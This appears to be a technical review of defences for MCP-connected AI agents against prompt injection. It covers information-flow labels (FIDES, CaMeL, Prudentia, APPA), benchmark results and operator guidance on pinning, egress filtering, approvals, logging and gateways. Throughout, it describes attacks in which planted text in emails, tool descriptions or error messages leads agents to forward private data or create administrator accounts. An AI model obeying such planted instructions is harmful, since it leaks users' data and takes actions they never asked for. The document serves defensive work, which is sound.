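Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues use two main policies. One allows a consequential action only if its label is trusted. The other allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

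In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. Suppose the agent reads one email from a colleague and one from a stranger, and the stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the colleague's email to the stranger.

| Data | Origin | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Colleague's email | Trusted | User, colleague, manager |
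| Stranger's email | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Model's context after reading both | Untrusted | User, colleague, manager |
| Proposed email to the stranger | Untrusted | User, colleague, manager |

The model follows the instruction and proposes the email in the last row. The call fails the first policy because the model proposed it in an untrusted context, and the second because the stranger isn't a permitted reader. The host therefore refuses to send the email.

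The policies can also block the summary that the user wanted. The manager is allowed to read it, so it passes the second policy, but it fails the first because the stranger's text is in the context. If the operator requires both policies, the host must block the summary or ask the user. If passing either policy is enough, the host sends the summary, and the stranger may have influenced its contents.

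FIDES reduces this problem by storing a tool result in a variable whenever the result would tighten the label on the context, and showing the planning model only the variable's name. In this example, it would hide both emails. The planner would have a quarantined model summarise them, receive the name of a third variable containing the summary, and propose sending that to the manager. The policy can allow the body of the message to be untrusted. The stranger could therefore spoil the summary but couldn't change who receives it, because the decision to send and the choice of recipient would both come from the user's request.

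If the planner needs information from a variable, it can either open the variable and take on the more restrictive label, or send a limited query to the quarantined model. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no, which carries one bit, and reject untrusted free text.

These labels miss one kind of leak. If an agent opens one web page when a medical test is positive and another when it is negative, whoever runs the site learns the result, although neither request contains it. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule against it would block too much ordinary work, and they describe the leaked information as limited, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that such leaks can be made efficient.

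Labels also tend to become too strict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. After enough steps, every item carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Tracking smaller pieces of the context separately would help, but a model processes its context as one stream of tokens, so it isn't clear where to divide it.

### How well CaMeL and FIDES work

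With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. In contrast, *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that CaMeL and ELBA resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks without policy enforcement. One likely reason for the difference is that FIDES lets its planner open a variable and read the attacker's text, and CaMeL doesn't.

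Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, left the AgentDojo benchmark out of their tests because frontier models now resist its attacks without any defence. A perfect AgentDojo score is therefore weak evidence for a design tested with a recent model. The argument for why these designs work is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting anything.

Kolluri and colleagues, a group that includes most of the FIDES researchers, report that designs of this kind use more tokens and have completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks. When both had to follow the same policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced the number of tasks it completed by 6.3%.

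Kolluri and colleagues object that the 30% figure compares unlike things. The protected agent works alone, while the unprotected one would in practice stop and ask a person before each risky action. They therefore counted the approvals each design needed on the tasks it completed. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. These are the results with the model o3-mini:

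| Design | Approvals needed, all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policies only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2% against 75.7%). Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten tool calls.

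Requiring fewer approvals improves security, since people who see fewer prompts are more likely to read them. But the study assumes that the user rejects every malicious request, which is optimistic. Endorsement makes a user's mistake more harmful, because endorsing a poisoned document turns off the protection for everything in it.

Prudentia also blocked every attack, without needing any approvals, in WASP, a benchmark of browser agents on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites. The attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. However, these tasks are the easiest for this kind of design, because the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and Prudentia never had to read the untrusted text.

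### A version for MCP gateways

APPA, which Kravchenko and colleagues released in July 2026, is the strongest successor for MCP users. Its checks can run in a gateway, a program between the host and its MCP servers, so nobody has to retrain the model.

The gateway checks each call twice. Before the call, it works out what label the result would have, which matters when a tool reads and sends in one step. In one test, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. A check of the current label alone would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA adds the ledger's label first and blocks the call. After a permitted call, the gateway checks what the tool actually returned before the model receives it.

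When APPA blocks a call, it also looks for a permitted way to continue. The agent may have to complete an earlier step, get approval for that exact call, or run the data through an approved filter. It can also start a temporary copy of itself that reads the untrusted text and returns an answer in a fixed format. The copy inherits the original's labels, because otherwise an agent could use it to remove the labels from private data. Discarding the copy doesn't undo its external actions, such as sending an email.

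Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 long office tasks. They used three recent models, and in half of the runs the prompts encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions. The table gives the ranges across models and prompts.

| Benchmark and design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, APPA | 64.2–76.7% | 0% |
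| AgentThreatBench, two FIDES setups | 24.2–74.2% | 0–30.8% |
| Bench-Corp, APPA | 87–91% | 0% |
| Bench-Corp, two FIDES setups | 36–46% | 26–35% |

No attack on APPA succeeded in 1,320 runs, but the runs repeat 44 task designs, as Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge. With 95% confidence, 1,320 independent runs without a successful attack would put the true success rate below about 0.2%, while 44 would put it only below about 7%.

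The comparison with FIDES is much weaker. The researchers set up both versions of FIDES themselves, with policies that don't cover several things Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. FIDES was bound to miss attacks that its policies didn't mention, so the table mainly shows that detailed policies work better than general ones. With every model, APPA completed fewer of the poisoned-memory tasks than one of the FIDES setups. The lead author also lists an affiliation with a company, Archestra.

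With one of the models, APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. This fell to 56.5% without the temporary copies and to 35.0% without the suggestions for continuing. Attacks never succeeded in any of these tests. An MCP gateway alone can't create the copies, because that requires control over the model's context, so a company that installs only the gateway should expect many more legitimate tasks to fail. Neither benchmark was designed for MCP, so how many would fail with real servers is unknown.

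### Agents that call tools by writing code

Some hosts now support code execution, which Anthropic and Cloudflare have both introduced. The model writes one program that makes all the tool calls, instead of proposing them one at a time. The program runs in a separate environment, and only its final result returns to the model's context. For example, the program can compute a summary of a file of several gigabytes without the model reading the file.

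Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary tool calling with code execution in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 34 tasks that each used up to three of ten MCP servers. Code execution usually took one turn, while ordinary calling often took dozens. Code execution also used fewer tokens and less time on average, and it saved the most tokens on tasks with two or three servers. A few code execution runs were very slow, however, because the agent spent a long time looking for tools.

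GPT-4o's ratings of the work were similar for most tasks. Code execution did worse on some three-server tasks, where the program left out a condition that an agent working step by step could have detected. Code execution suits calculations and large batches better than open-ended reading.

Code execution should also reduce some exposure to injection. If a program copies an email from one service to another, the model never reads the email, much as in FIDES. But other outside text still reaches the model, and the code it then writes can do a lot at once. Felendler and colleagues listed sixteen classes of attack and tested four, using a database server they partly controlled. Two of the four worked with both ways of calling tools. In one, the agent read a file while looking for tools, and text in that file reversed a query, so the agent listed the people who did not have access to a door.

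They report that the other two worked only with code execution. In the more serious one, a tool returned an error message with a planted instruction. The agent read the message to repair its program, and the new program created an administrator account before running the user's query. In the other, a tool returned the wrong person's passkey, and the program used it to look up that person's doors.

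The second result is doubtful evidence against code execution, because an agent that made the calls one at a time would receive the same wrong passkey and have no better way of knowing whose it was. The first result is more convincing. An ordinary agent also reads error messages and could obey one, but code execution makes this worse because the agent rewrites and runs the program automatically, which leaves fewer points where a person could intervene.

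CaMeL also has a model write code, so that isn't the problem by itself. The results of tool calls can't change CaMeL's plan, whereas in the design that Felendler and colleagues tested, an error sends outside text back to the model, which then writes a new plan.

A sandbox wouldn't have stopped the program from creating the administrator account, because the program was allowed to create accounts. Felendler and colleagues added checks on the code before it ran and had a separate model inspect tool descriptions, results and errors for instructions. These defences blocked all four attacks in every trial, but the researchers didn't test them against an attacker who knew about them. An attacker could also try to fool the inspecting model, because it reads the attacker's text.

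### Who supplies the labels?

Information-flow control depends on accurate labels, which are hard to assign in MCP because the servers come from many different parties. A single correct label can require information held in several places. GitHub's server can look up who wrote a comment, but whether that person is trusted is something only the company using the server knows. That company may not know which fields of a tool's result a stranger can write. The list of people allowed to read a file may be in a third system, such as the company's directory.

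MCP could carry the labels, which FIDES already reads from a metadata field that can cover a whole tool result or each part of it. Meta suggests that tool calls could declare a Rule of Two configuration, so that a host could allow an action, refuse it or ask for approval. The trust and sensitivity labels that GitHub and OpenAI proposed would standardize part of this in MCP.

But a standard field wouldn't guarantee that the labels are accurate, just as it doesn't for MCP's existing hints. *Breaking the Protocol* lists the lack of capability attestation among MCP's weaknesses, meaning the protocol has no way to verify a server's claims about itself.

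Tool descriptions are an even bigger gap. FIDES and Prudentia both assume the tools are honest, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly leave tool poisoning out of scope. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the planted instruction was in a tool description, so these designs would have treated it as trusted. Prudentia lets an agent send data if the decision came from a trusted context or if the recipient may read the data. The message to the attacker would have met the first condition, but an operator who required both would have blocked it because the attacker wasn't permitted to read the user's chats.

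A sensible rule is that a server's labels can tighten the operator's policy but never loosen it. The operator might treat all text from a web-fetching server as untrusted, however the server labels it, and allow the payroll server to return trusted text for three named readers. APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, does something similar for unlabelled tools. It marks their results as unknown and lets the agent keep working with them. If the agent then proposes an action that depends on the missing label, an approved program can supply one, up to a limit set in advance. Without such a program, APPA refuses the action.

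*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might be trusted more and get a less restrictive label. This would help against the forged GitHub comment, because the host would check the maintainer's identity instead of leaving the model to infer it from the text. It wouldn't help if the maintainer had pasted in a stranger's instructions, or if the genuine provider had sent the injection, as in Alibaba Cloud's case.

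The operator therefore has to make the final decisions, and a company with fifty servers may have hundreds of tools to review. With APPA's approach, the company can start by labeling only the few tools that send data, spend money or delete things, then label the sources that feed them when a refusal shows that a label is missing. Until then, missing labels lead only to refused work, provided that the company hasn't overlooked a tool that can do any of those things.

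## What should an operator do before and after adding a connection?

The operator who has to label an agent's tools also decides which servers to connect, what they can reach and when to remove them. These decisions matter most for an agent without information-flow control, because little else limits what a planted instruction can do. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives the fullest official advice on them in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, released on 20 May 2026.

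### Where the official advice differs

Three weeks earlier, on 1 May (CISA, 2026), the NSA and five other agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had published general advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Yet in its press release, the NSA offers the MCP guidance to organisations in "high-stakes or production environments" (NSA, 2026). An organisation that followed the joint advice would have little need for the MCP guidance. Most likely, the joint rule is a default, and the NSA also wanted to help organisations that will go ahead anyway.

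In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model. To apply this test, an operator would look at the agent's tools rather than its task. An agent that summarises email can read the whole mailbox, even though the task sounds low-risk.

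*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, has a long list of controls but sets no limit on what agents should do. Its editors are from NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has a beta version of a Top 10 for MCP. OWASP lists exposed tokens first and prompt injection sixth but gives no frequencies, so the order doesn't show which risk is most likely.

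Some of this advice is already dated. The coalition recommends dynamic client registration where a client can't register in advance, but the July 2026 version of MCP deprecated that method. The NSA says MCP often reverses the usual roles of client and server, but the client makes nearly all the requests. Sampling, one of the few kinds of request a server can make, is now deprecated too.

All these organisations support their advice mainly with known attacks and flaws. These are good evidence of danger, but they don't show that the recommended controls work. Other sources provide much more evidence for some controls than for others.

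### Before connecting a server

An operator should first ask whether the agent needs the connection. The six agencies suggest looking for ways to reduce or drop a repetitive task before giving it to an agent. Similarly, a weekly export of twenty sales figures might replace standing access to the customer database. David C judges the possible harm by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. The operator should also check whether the connection would give the agent the one property it lacks for a complete attack path. Declining a connection protects against every attack that needs it, but the operator's assessment can become outdated, for instance when a colleague links a public form to a database that used to be internal.

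An operator who decides to add a connection should first vet the server. The NSA advises choosing a maintained project, since the MCP project has archived many popular servers, and putting its code through the organisation's strictest audit. These steps help with flaws that nobody will repair, such as the one in the old Puppeteer server. They would have done little against postmark-mcp, the package that copied users' email to its developer, because the first fifteen versions worked normally and an auditor could have approved any of them. Asking Postmark might have worked better, because the company had not published a server on npm and could have told the user that the package wasn't its own.

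The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning, which means fixing the exact version of a package by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes whenever the file does. The installer then blocks every other version until somebody approves it. Users who had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would not have received the malicious one automatically. Pinning would also have protected users of dforge-mcp during its brief hijacking.

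But pinning a server's code doesn't stop the text it sends from changing. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the fact-of-the-day server changed its tool description on the second launch, and it didn't need a new package to do so. The operator should also record each tool's name, description and parameter definitions at approval, and block the tool if any of them changes. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval, and that users often don't know this has happened. For a remote server, this record is the only thing the operator can pin, because the code runs on someone else's machine.

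The comparison has to use the list that the host receives, because a malicious server could recognise a separate nightly script and send it the old descriptions. For example, Alibaba Cloud's injected text appeared only when a request carried the official tool's identifying string. The comparison would still miss a server that keeps its descriptions the same but changes what it does with the data.

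### Setting limits on the server

Many servers offer more tools than a user needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions. The coalition prefers tools built for one purpose, such as a tool that runs one prepared database query rather than any query. An agent that only summarises bug reports doesn't need the tool that opens pull requests. Hiding that tool from the model doesn't reduce the token's permissions, so a narrower token is the better control where the service offers one. Narrowing the token is also the advice with the best experimental support, from Hagverdiyev's tests of narrow scopes.

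A local server needs a sandbox, because otherwise it runs with all the user's privileges. The NSA lists operating-system controls that can provide one, including AppArmor and SELinux on Linux and AppContainers on Windows, and says the operator should explicitly deny access to files and networks that the server doesn't need. A sandbox that exposed only one project folder would have contained much of the damage from the flaws in Anthropic's Git server. The coalition warns against treating an ordinary container as a strong boundary and suggests adding stronger isolation, such as gVisor or Kata Containers. The stronger isolation is sensible for a server that runs code written by a model, but an ordinary container is still much better than no isolation.

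The Model Context Protocol also requires hosts that install local servers with one click to show the full, exact command they are about to run and identify it as potentially dangerous. Some users will notice a second command at the end of a long line, but most people can't judge whether even the first command is safe, so this rule is no substitute for having an administrator choose the server.

The coalition also tells organisations to run clients and servers in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that protect a program from the machine's administrator. These environments could protect a server on rented hardware. But they do nothing about a planted instruction, and the coalition concedes they don't fix vulnerabilities in the code they protect, so an office with ten connections has more urgent work.

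### Where can the server send data?

The NSA recommends a filtering outgoing proxy, a form of egress filter. The operator blocks the server's machine from reaching the internet directly and sends its traffic through a program that allows connections only to listed destinations. If planted text leads the agent to request an attacker's URL with a customer's record in it, the proxy refuses the connection, however the attack is worded.

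If the list permits all of GitHub, it also permits publishing there, so it would have allowed the Pacman leak, which went out through a pull request. The NSA wants rules for specific addresses and methods. On an encrypted connection, a proxy can normally read the name of the site but not the rest of the address, so enforcing these rules requires it to decrypt the traffic. That takes more work and gives the proxy access to everything that passes through it. In the Supabase demonstration, the stolen tokens stayed in the company's own database until the attacker opened the ticket.

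A filter has the same weakness against malicious packages. It would stop a package that sends stolen files to an unknown machine, but it would probably have missed postmark-mcp's blind copies, which could go out through the same mail service as the genuine messages. The filter also doesn't cover a remote server's requests, because those come from the vendor's machine.

Model Context Protocol recommends egress proxies for a different purpose, which is to keep clients from reaching internal systems. While obtaining a token, a client contacts several addresses that a malicious server can supply, and one of them could point to an internal system. This is another form of server-side request forgery. A client that runs on a company's own server should use a proxy that blocks internal destinations, even if it allows the whole public web. The two purposes need different sets of rules, and an operator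 who sets up only one set could easily assume that both are in place.

Before giving the agent real data, the operator can test these limits directly by attempting the calls an attacker would want, from the agent's machine and with its credentials, and checking that each one fails. A test with a planted instruction is also useful, but if the model ignores the instruction, the controls behind it go untested. The six agencies recommend starting in a sandbox and adding access and autonomy in stages.

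### Which actions should a person approve?

The six agencies say that the operator or the system's designer, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Their examples of such actions are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs. The coalition recommends settings that keep the confirmation prompt on and that ordinary users can't change. This would fix the lack of a confirmation prompt in LayerX's calendar attack.

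A locked prompt creates a lot of work for the user if it covers every call. Suppose an office agent makes 60 tool calls on each of 250 working days, and one call in the year is malicious (these numbers are invented). The user would have to approve about 15,000 calls to refuse that one. If the host required approval only for messages to new recipients, at two a day, the number would fall to about 500. For an agent that browses all day, an egress filter is therefore a better control on outgoing network traffic than approval prompts.

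The coalition lists approval fatigue among its threats and warns against relying only on the user, but neither it nor Invariant gives figures. There is some evidence that prompts help, because most of the attacks that failed in Tenet's tests with false error reports involved agents that asked before running an unfamiliar command. Those results don't show how the same developers would respond after seeing many prompts in a week. The recommendation to require approval rests mostly on judgement, but it is reasonable for irreversible actions.

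The contents of the prompt also matter. In the WhatsApp demonstration, spaces pushed the stolen chats out of view, and in the addition example Cursor didn't show the login key it was about to send. A host could prevent both tricks by showing every argument in full and making long runs of spaces visible. Showing where the recipient's address came from would also help, because "Send to an address found in a web page" is a much better warning than an unfamiliar address alone. None of this would have stopped the forged GitHub comment, which seemed to be exactly what the developer had asked for.

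Some attacks consist entirely of actions that look harmless. The attack through Anthropic's two servers created a repository, wrote a file and staged a file, and a developer might readily approve all three. An agent might also read a customer's record and then search the web for a phrase that contains the customer's address. The user can't judge that search without knowing that the agent read the record. The host should show the earlier steps with each approval request, especially any outside text or private data the agent has read since the user's last instruction. Long histories are tiring to read, so this is another reason to ask for approval rarely.

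The coalition's second suggestion is for the server to request the user's confirmation through MCP's elicitation feature. A legitimate payment server could then do so even if the user had turned off the host's own prompts, but this wouldn't protect against a malicious server, which would omit the request.

The six agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate importance. This could catch a random mistake by one agent, but it is weaker against an injection, because agents that run on the same model and read the same planted text may all make the same error.

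### What should the logs contain?

The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. From tool names alone, an investigator of the Pacman attack would learn only that the agent listed issues, read some files and opened a pull request. With the parameters, the investigator could also see that the files came from private repositories and that the pull request was public.

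The log should record the agent's own identity as well as the user's. The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every call. Giving each agent a separate identity would at least let an investigator distinguish its calls from those of the employee whose account it uses.

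David C goes further than the NSA and suggests that operators may need to keep the model's full input and output. Full logs are more useful after an attack. A hash can show whether a GitHub issue still has the text that the agent read, but if the attacker has since edited the issue, the hash can't be used to recover the original. But full logs grow quickly and collect private data in one place. The six agencies also warn that much of the material is repetitive and makes the important entries hard to find. A company could keep full text for a few weeks and only parameters and hashes after that. It should also keep the logs where the agent can't write to them.

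The most promising signal for live monitoring is a complete attack path, in which the agent reads outside text, accesses private data, and then takes an outward action. An alarm based on this sequence alone would go off constantly for an agent that answers customers' mail, because its normal work follows the same steps. The rule also has to include something unusual, such as the agent reading a private file that the task didn't require or opening a repository for the first time.

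David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. This fits *IterInject*, where most of the successful attacks needed revision. But an attacker can refine the attack on their own copy of the host, so the company might receive only the finished version. Failed calls are easy to monitor and worth an alert, but a log without them is weak evidence of safety.

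### Why does the NSA urge caution about gateways?

An MCP gateway receives the tool lists, proposed calls and results, so it can hide unwanted tools, withhold tool descriptions that have changed, check parameters and keep one log for all connections. The coalition recommends using gateways or proxies to centralize this kind of work, particularly logging, because otherwise every component needs its own implementation.

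The NSA is more reserved, saying that security proxies which understand MCP "remain limited and are still maturing" and that operators should use them with caution, especially for sensitive data. The two disagree less than they seem to, because the coalition mainly wants gateways to centralise functions such as logging, while the NSA is discussing products that inspect messages for planted instructions. Ordinary software can centralise those functions, but finding planted instructions depends on detectors, which have a poor record against an attacker who adapts.

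The NSA recommends filtering tool output, including by scanning for disallowed keywords. David C warns against keyword scanning because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The evidence supports him, as Sentry's filter against false error reports had the same weakness. A gateway that blocks a tool by name or compares a description with an approved copy avoids this weakness. David C also advises distrusting any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

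Gateways also have limits. A gateway doesn't receive calls to the host's built-in shell or browser, or to a local server that the host starts directly. It normally receives the proposed call without the user's request, so it can't check whether the call fits the task. It also can't detect what a server does after receiving a call, which is when postmark-mcp added its extra recipient.

A gateway also creates a new target. It handles data from every connection and may hold all their credentials, so a flaw in it could expose more than a flaw in any single server. This is a good reason to heed the NSA's caution about sensitive data. A company might first route low-risk connections through the gateway, then add the payroll server once it has audited the gateway as strictly as the payroll system.

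### Reviewing, patching and removing connections

Pinning a server to one version also delays its security fixes. The NSA recommends a formal process for following security notices and an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with its version, patch history and known problems. With an inventory, an operator can find every copy of the Git server in minutes instead of asking each developer. Operators should install a fix right away if attackers can already exploit the flaw. If an update fixes no known flaw, it makes sense to wait a few days, which would have been long enough to avoid the malicious dforge-mcp release.

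When a tool's description changes, the reviewer should compare the old and new text instead of rereading only the new one. Most changes will be routine, but a change deserves attention if it mentions other tools, adds a free-text parameter, or tells the model to do something before or after its task. It helps to block the tool until the review is finished, because a description can influence the model as soon as the host loads it.

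An inventory contains only the servers that somebody reported. The NSA therefore recommends scanning the network regularly for unauthorised or unprotected MCP servers and comparing each scan with the last, because servers can change ports. A local server that communicates over stdio doesn't listen on the network, so these scans can't find it. To find such servers, the operator has to check the hosts' configuration files on employees' computers. SANDWORM_MODE, the worm that registered a malicious server in coding assistants, would have left its entry in those files.

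When a connection is no longer useful, the operator should first revoke its access token or API key at the service, then remove the server from the host's settings. If the operator only removes the server, the credential may still work, and a copy may remain in a backup, a log or another program's settings. Revoking is much easier if every connection has its own credential. Model Context Protocol points out that revoking one broad token disrupts everything that depends on it, which gives people a strong reason to delay revoking it.

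The coalition recommends formal procedures to make sure that a retired server is completely removed, and it is right to treat removal as a task that someone should be responsible for. Nobody complains about an unused connection, so it may stay in place for a year until an attacker uses it through an injected instruction.

### Splitting an office agent in two

The office agent from the earlier path count had four connections: mail, web fetching, a code repository and a read-only customer database. Together they allowed up to 27 paths for stealing data and 9 for making harmful changes. The six agencies advise separating agents by function and strictly controlling what passes between them. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that tools for public data are kept apart from those for health or financial records.

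The NSA's grouping doesn't fully account for who can write the data. In the Supabase demonstration, customers' tickets and secret tokens were both sensitive, and they sat in the same database. The operator therefore also has to ask where strangers' text comes in. That suggests splitting the office agent into one agent for correspondence and another for internal records, with separate credentials and no shared memory or files.

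| Capability | Original agent | Correspondence agent | Records agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read incoming mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send mail | Yes | Yes, with approval for new recipients | No |
| Open web pages | Any site | Approved sites only | No |
| Read the customer database | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read and change private repositories | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read issues and publish on public repositories | Yes | No | No |

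The operator can make these changes one at a time. The table adds up the paths in both agents after each step.

| Step | Paths for stealing data | Paths for harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all four connections | 27 | 9 |
| Two agents, with the connections otherwise unchanged | 6 | 5 |
| Repository access limited to private projects that only employees can write to | 4 | 4 |
| Web fetching limited to approved sites | 2 | 2 |

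The split alone removes 21 of the 27 paths for stealing data. A web page or an email can no longer lead an agent to the customer database or the private code. Of the remaining six paths, four begin with an email or a web page and take data from the mailbox. The other two begin with a stranger's issue in the repository and publish either private code or customer records there. The second step removes those two paths, along with the public-issue attack that worked in the Pacman demonstration.

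That step may not remove every path from the records agent, because many private projects include third-party libraries with README files written by outsiders. If the agent followed instructions in one of these files, it could still damage the company's code, although it would have no tool for sending customer records to a stranger. A developer should review the agent's changes before any automated system runs them, since the changed code might be able to send data out by itself.

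The last step works only if no approved site passes what it receives to an outsider. Two attack paths remain after that step. One starts with a web page and the other with an email, and in both the agent searches the mailbox and emails the results to the attacker. Requiring approval for new recipients covers only some of these attacks. If the attacker has already written to the company, their address isn't new to the agent, and an instruction planted in their email could ask for other customers' details in the reply.

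David C and ELBA both favour limiting a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, which could close the gap. The operator could start a fresh copy of the correspondence agent for each conversation, with access to that conversation and nothing else in the mailbox. The agent could then reveal to the sender only what the sender had already seen, but it could no longer look up how a colleague answered the same question last month.

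Other work becomes slower too. When a customer emails about an order, the correspondence agent can't look it up, so an employee has to give the customer number to the records agent and copy the answer back. If 40 such emails arrive a day and each takes a minute and a half (both figures are invented), that takes an hour a day. A developer who wants to fix a publicly reported bug has to read the report and describe the problem to the records agent in their own words, because pasting the report would expose the agent to text written by a stranger.

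The company could save that hour by linking the two agents, but if they exchange free text, an instruction planted in an email can reach the records agent, and customer data can get back to an agent that sends mail. A safer link would carry only a customer number and one of a few fixed questions. Ordinary code would check that the number belongs to the sender's verified address and put the answer into a template addressed to the customer on record, without passing it through the correspondence agent. Somebody has to build and maintain that link, and other questions will still go to an employee.
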